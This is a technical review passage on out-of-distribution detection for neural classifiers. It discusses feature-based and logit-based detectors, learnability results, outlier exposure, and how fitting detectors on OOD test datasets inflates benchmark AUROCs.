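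A detector based on features tests whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. One based on logits or class probabilities tests whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain. Neither directly tests whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn the features that distinguish both from dogs.

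### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then tried to detect dogs using the Mahalanobis distance, which amounts to fitting Gaussian densities to the features. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Most of what distinguishes a cat from an airplane or a truck also distinguishes a dog from them.

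This is the feature collapse that Mukhoti and colleagues tried to prevent. A better density estimate would not help. The network computes its logits from these features, so detectors based on logits have the same problem.

A network with only three classes is an extreme case, since one with 1,000 classes has to learn many more distinctions. To measure how much information is missing from the features of networks with many classes, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD datasets. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD features and tested it on held-out features. They call this classifier an oracle because it uses OOD data that a real detector wouldn't have. It still made errors on the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid.

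The oracle's performance is an upper limit only for linear scores. Suppose ID features follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and OOD features lie on a ring of radius 5 around its centre. By symmetry, every linear score has an AUROC of 50%, but distance from the centre separates ID from OOD features almost perfectly. Li and colleagues themselves call the oracle a proxy for the best possible performance.

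A linear fit appears to be a good proxy on real features. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) ran a similar test on 11 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets. The linear fit reached an average AUROC of 98.91%, compared with 99.08% for a small neural network given the same features.

These averages also suggest that missing information is usually a smaller problem than the dog example implies. In Lee and Kang's comparison, the best detector that used no OOD data reached about 89%, so most of its shortfall came from not using information that the features contained. More information is missing when the new classes resemble the old ones. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the usual 1,000, the oracle's error stayed above 5% even for the largest model Li and colleagues tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

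### Choosing directions in feature space

A detector may fail to use this information because the directions that matter in feature space are unknown. Suppose ID features follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and the features of a new class are shifted by 3 along one of them. A score that uses only that dimension has an AUROC of 98%. The Mahalanobis distance adds up all 100 dimensions, and its AUROC is only about 67%. But if another new class is shifted along a different dimension, the first score's AUROC falls to 50%, while that of the Mahalanobis distance stays at about 67%.

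Li and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ID and OOD features together. They computed the Mahalanobis distance in the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of those directions, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

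The features make this gain possible, but a user couldn't achieve it in practice because choosing the directions requires the OOD images. The 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to identify useful directions from ID data alone. With vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis distance or did worse.

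What a detector recognises as new can also depend on what its classifier uses to classify. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compares how well detectors recognise foreign marks that do and don't resemble the region of interest, the part of the image relevant to the classifier's task. A kernel density estimate fitted to the features had an AUROC of 80.7% for ink marks that resembled this region and 55.7% for ink marks that didn't. Four other feature-based detectors showed the same pattern, with gaps between 7 and 26 points. When the foreign objects were colour charts, however, all five gaps were under 2 points.

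### Doubt about labels in photographs and text

Li and colleagues show with ordinary photographs what Mukhoti and colleagues had shown with ambiguous digits, that logit-based detectors can mistake ambiguous ID inputs for OOD ones. Many ImageNet images contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is reasonably unsure how to label them. Logit-based detectors separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. They can also mistake OOD images for ID ones. The networks were as confident about striped textures as about ID images, and all the logit-based scores performed close to chance on them.

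Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the softmax baseline accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images when it accepted 95% of ID images. The figures for the maximum logit, energy and entropy were also above 60%. Larger models did better, but on ImageNet-OOD the baseline still accepted 56% of the images with the largest transformer, compared with 77% with a ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the sentences came from image captions instead of the original sources, logit-based detectors accepted at least 95% of them. This is only weak evidence against the detectors, because rejecting those inputs would not necessarily be useful. The caption dataset uses the same three labels, so the model may well answer correctly.

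### What success on far OOD inputs shows

Detectors built on classifiers often work, even if they measure the wrong thing. Lee and Kang compare detectors by their average AUROC on near and far OOD datasets, for 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They used the test data to choose the number of neighbours for the nearest-neighbour detector, which favours that detector.

| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
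|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.2% | 85.2% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Energy | 71.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 89.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 79.9% | 92.3% | 75.4% | 81.2% |

Unusual features are not the same thing as an unfamiliar image, but an AUROC of 92% means that they are strong evidence of one. Li and colleagues show that this connection can fail and that nothing in classifier training maintains it, but not that it is usually weak. Even so, the normalised Mahalanobis detector accepted 34% of the far OOD images when it accepted 95% of ID images.

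Li and colleagues acknowledge some of these successes. They report that combining features and logits helps detect textures, which they count as far OOD, and they recommend pretraining on many classes as a partial remedy. They object more strongly to using these methods to detect new classes that resemble the old ones. The dog example is most relevant to this case, and most of the table's AUROCs for it are below 80%.

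They also reject generative models as a general solution, partly because a wrong density can detect OOD inputs better than the exact one, as Zhang and colleagues had shown. Suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact ID density has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model wrongly centred far to the left assigns lower density to larger inputs and has an AUROC of 92.1%. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet features. When they replaced the fitted covariance of a Gaussian mixture with a cruder one, the mixture fit the ID features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

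A density may also capture differences that the user doesn't care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of every breed gives a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. Someone who wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs would rather ignore breed.

Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should at least aim to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Because that probability depends on p(x|OOD), their criticism applies even to a detector that computes p(x|D) exactly. The additional loss of information in the features is specific to classifiers.

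### Whether ID data are enough

Fang, Li and colleagues studied the problem mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They considered a set of possible situations, each with an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. OOD detection is learnable in that set if some algorithm, given only ID data, approaches the best achievable performance in every situation as the amount of data grows. The same rate of improvement must hold across all the situations.

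They prove that this is impossible if the set includes every situation, because ID and OOD inputs can then overlap. For example, suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs are spread evenly over either the left half or the right half. A detector that knew which half could reach an AUROC of 75%. But the training data are the same in both situations, so an algorithm must choose its detector without knowing which half it is. The average of that detector's two AUROCs equals its AUROC against an equal mixture of the two OOD distributions. That mixture is identical to the ID distribution, so the average is always 50%. In at least one situation, the detector is therefore 25 points or more below the best possible AUROC, and more training data cannot change this.

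For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that when ID and OOD data do not overlap, OOD detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, and an algorithm could memorise every ID image and flag all others. But this helps little in practice because there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size.

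Their positive results cover narrower sets of situations. They conclude that OOD detection for images is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both class and style, which agrees with the better results on far OOD inputs. They also say that we shouldn't expect any single algorithm to work in every situation.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic and study a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to depend on the situation. Suppose OOD inputs always lie at least some distance from ID inputs, but that distance may be arbitrarily small. For each distance, some number of training points is enough, but no single number is enough for all distances. They show that weakening the requirement in this way turns several negative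 results into positive ones. It cannot help in the example with the two halves, because no amount of ID data distinguishes the situations there.

### Outlier exposure

If ID data are not enough, one can add examples of OOD inputs. Outlier exposure does this during classifier training, using the loss

L = E_in[−log q(y|x)] + α E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log q(k|x)]

where q is the network's class probability, K is the number of classes and α sets the weight of the outliers. The first term is the usual loss on ID images. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier.

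For each input, the output that minimises the total loss is an average of the two targets, weighted by how often each applies:

q(y|x) = r(x) p(y|x) + (1 − r(x))/K, with r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + α p_out(x))

Meinke and Hein used this formula with two fitted densities. With outlier exposure, the network learns the ratio of the densities without estimating either one. Its ideal output contains information about where x came from, so Li and colleagues are only partly right that the network remains unsuited to the task because it has only ID classes to choose from. But the output combines this information with uncertainty about the label. With ten classes, an input with r = 0.5 and an obvious label has a top probability of 0.55. An input that certainly comes from the ID distribution, but whose most likely label has only a 55% chance of being right, has the same top probability.

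The ratio also depends on which outliers the network was trained on. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.98% on photographs of scenes but only 75.5% on CIFAR-10, whose images look much more like the training data.

Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network using Tiny ImageNet images as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the outliers. The network's classification accuracy also fell by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes that came from other sources or had added corruption. Some of those images probably resembled the outliers, which the network had been trained to be unsure about.

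Adding an extra class for OOD inputs has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This limitation matters less if a user knows what kinds of OOD inputs to expect and can collect representative examples.

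### Holding out a whole dataset

Many detectors use OOD data without retraining the classifier. They may use it to tune a constant, choose weights for several layers, or fit a direction in feature space. Researchers usually check the result on new images from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang point out that this check rules out the detector having memorised individual images, but it may still have learned to recognise the dataset.

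Lee and Kang compare two protocols to measure the difference. In the within protocol, they fit the detector on half of the ID images and half of the images from one OOD dataset, then test it on the remaining halves. In the hold-out protocol, they use the same test images and the same ID images for fitting, but take the OOD images for fitting from all the other datasets in the benchmark. The drop in AUROC from the first protocol to the second, which they call the inflation, is how much the detector gained from being fitted on images from the dataset it was tested on.

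Lee and Kang also used VarRatio as a reference that isn't fitted to OOD data. It divides the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance by the variance of the distances to all the classes, then takes the logarithm. The table gives the average AUROC first under the within protocol, then under the hold-out protocol. "Whitened" features are rescaled so that ordinary distance equals Mahalanobis distance.

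| What Lee and Kang fitted to OOD data | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% → 89.13% | 80.84% → 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% → 89.39% | 82.28% → 80.75% |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.09% → 90.15% | 85.23% → 80.42% |
| Linear score on whitened features | 98.91% → 91.65% | 94.51% → 74.70% |
| Neural network on whitened features | 99.08% → 91.41% | 94.21% → 74.54% |

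On ImageNet, the linear score lost about 7 points but still beat VarRatio, so part of what it learned applied to other datasets. On CIFAR-100, it lost about 20 points and ended up 6 points below VarRatio, which had used no OOD data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the CIFAR-100 detector accepted 26% of OOD images under the within protocol and 80% under the hold-out protocol.

The within protocol has the same design as Li and colleagues' oracle test, and the two results are consistent. OOD data can reveal directions that separate one dataset almost perfectly from the ID images, but these directions are much less useful for another dataset. An early sign of this appeared in 2018, when Lee and colleagues' detector, used with the CIFAR-100 network, caught far fewer house numbers after tuning on adversarial images instead of on house numbers.

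### Learning which dataset an image comes from

A fitted detector can learn to recognise a dataset by the classes its images resemble. For example, if images in a texture dataset often have features near the classes "honeycomb" and "velvet", a linear score that flags anything near those classes can detect new images from that dataset, but not photographs of unfamiliar plants.

To test this explanation, Lee and Kang fitted a linear score to the list of distances from an image to every class. In one version, each position in the list always belonged to the same class. In the other, they sorted the distances from smallest to largest, which keeps the values but hides which class each one belongs to. Both versions also included the length of the whitened feature vector. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points for the unsorted list and 3.1 for the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8.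 The unsorted list had the larger inflation on all 17 networks, even though both fits had the same number of parameters.

The number of parameters mattered less. With the 13 summary scores as input, Lee and Kang replaced the linear fit with progressively larger networks, up to about 540,000 parameters. The inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the AUROC on held-out datasets hardly changed.

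They also derived a formula for the inflation of a linear score. Let Δ be the vector from the mean whitened feature of the ID images to that of the OOD dataset in the test. A score fitted on that dataset points along Δ and separates the two means by the full length ‖Δ‖. A score fitted on the other datasets points along their average displacement. If the angle between that direction and Δ is θ, the score separates the means by only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The difference is

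‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

For example, if ‖Δ‖ is 2 and the angle is 60°, the separation falls from 2 to 1, which lowers the AUROC from 92% to 76% if the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The formula assumes ID and OOD features have the same covariance, but it predicted the measured differences well, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on ImageNet. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide which class is which and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it.

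Fitting on more datasets reduces the problem. With the unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, the inflation fell from 25.9 points when Lee and Kang fitted on one other dataset to 16.8 when they fitted on five, and it was still falling. The hold-out result therefore depends on how varied the available datasets are. It is also the wrong measure for someone who expects only one known kind of OOD input, such as images from a particular faulty scanner, because the within protocol would be closer to that use.

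### Why tuning one constant was harmless

OpenOOD designates one OOD dataset for choosing a detector's settings. Lee and Kang tested this practice on the score introduced in *MahaVar*, which is the smallest class distance minus α times the variance of the class distances. When they chose α on the designated dataset and tested the detector on all the datasets, the average AUROC was 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100. Choosing α under the hold-out protocol gave 89.41% and 80.73%, so using the designated dataset caused practically no inflation in AUROC.

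The single constant α can capture little about a dataset because it only changes the balance between the two parts of the score, and both parts ignore which class is which. Even so, choosing α separately on each test dataset, as in the second row of the table, inflated results by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

This test is not completely independent, because the designated datasets are also among the test datasets (one of five for ImageNet and one of six for CIFAR-100). Tuning also gained almost nothing, since VarRatio reached 89.13% and 80.84% without it. The experiment supports choosing one constant in this way, but it doesn't support choosing layer weights or a direction in feature space.

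### A trained class in the OOD test set

Even a detector that uses no OOD data can get a misleading result if the test set is wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traced one such result to a class of scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a transformer at random, records how its output changes, and fits a Gaussian to the changes on ID documents. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 32.6%, so it usually ranked memos as more ordinary than the ID test documents.

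This happened because the network had been trained on memos as one of its classes, and the detector's Gaussian had been fitted to them too, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network. The table gives the AUROC before and after this change for several detectors, and for a linear classifier that used the labels of both ID and OOD documents.

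| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to output changes | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier with labels | 100% | 98.5% |

The last row suggests a way to find this mistake without retraining the network. A linear classifier given labels can easily separate a class the network was trained on, because the network learned to separate it, but detectors fitted to ID data treat that class as ordinary. Balachandran's test therefore flags a test set when the linear classifier is nearly perfect and the best ordinary detector has an AUROC below 65%. It caught 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated test sets and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones.

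The test flagged one of 24 standard combinations of ID and OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of the pair rather than to contamination. The mistake with the memos therefore doesn't seem to be common in standard benchmarks and cannot explain their low AUROCs on near OOD inputs. Even in 19 clean settings, the linear classifier reached 87% to 100%, and no detector without OOD labels matched it. Balachandran considers this the same gap that Li and colleagues found with their oracle.

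Other kinds of contamination affect standard benchmarks more directly. Balachandran cites work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that in some OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images showed objects from ID classes. These test sets penalise a detector for correctly accepting those images. To avoid this problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, the dataset that Müller and Hein later used.

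Pretraining can have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose suddenly for some of the best ones, while classification accuracy barely changed. These models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. The images are OOD if D means only the 1,000 classes used for fine-tuning, but not if it includes everything the network was trained on.
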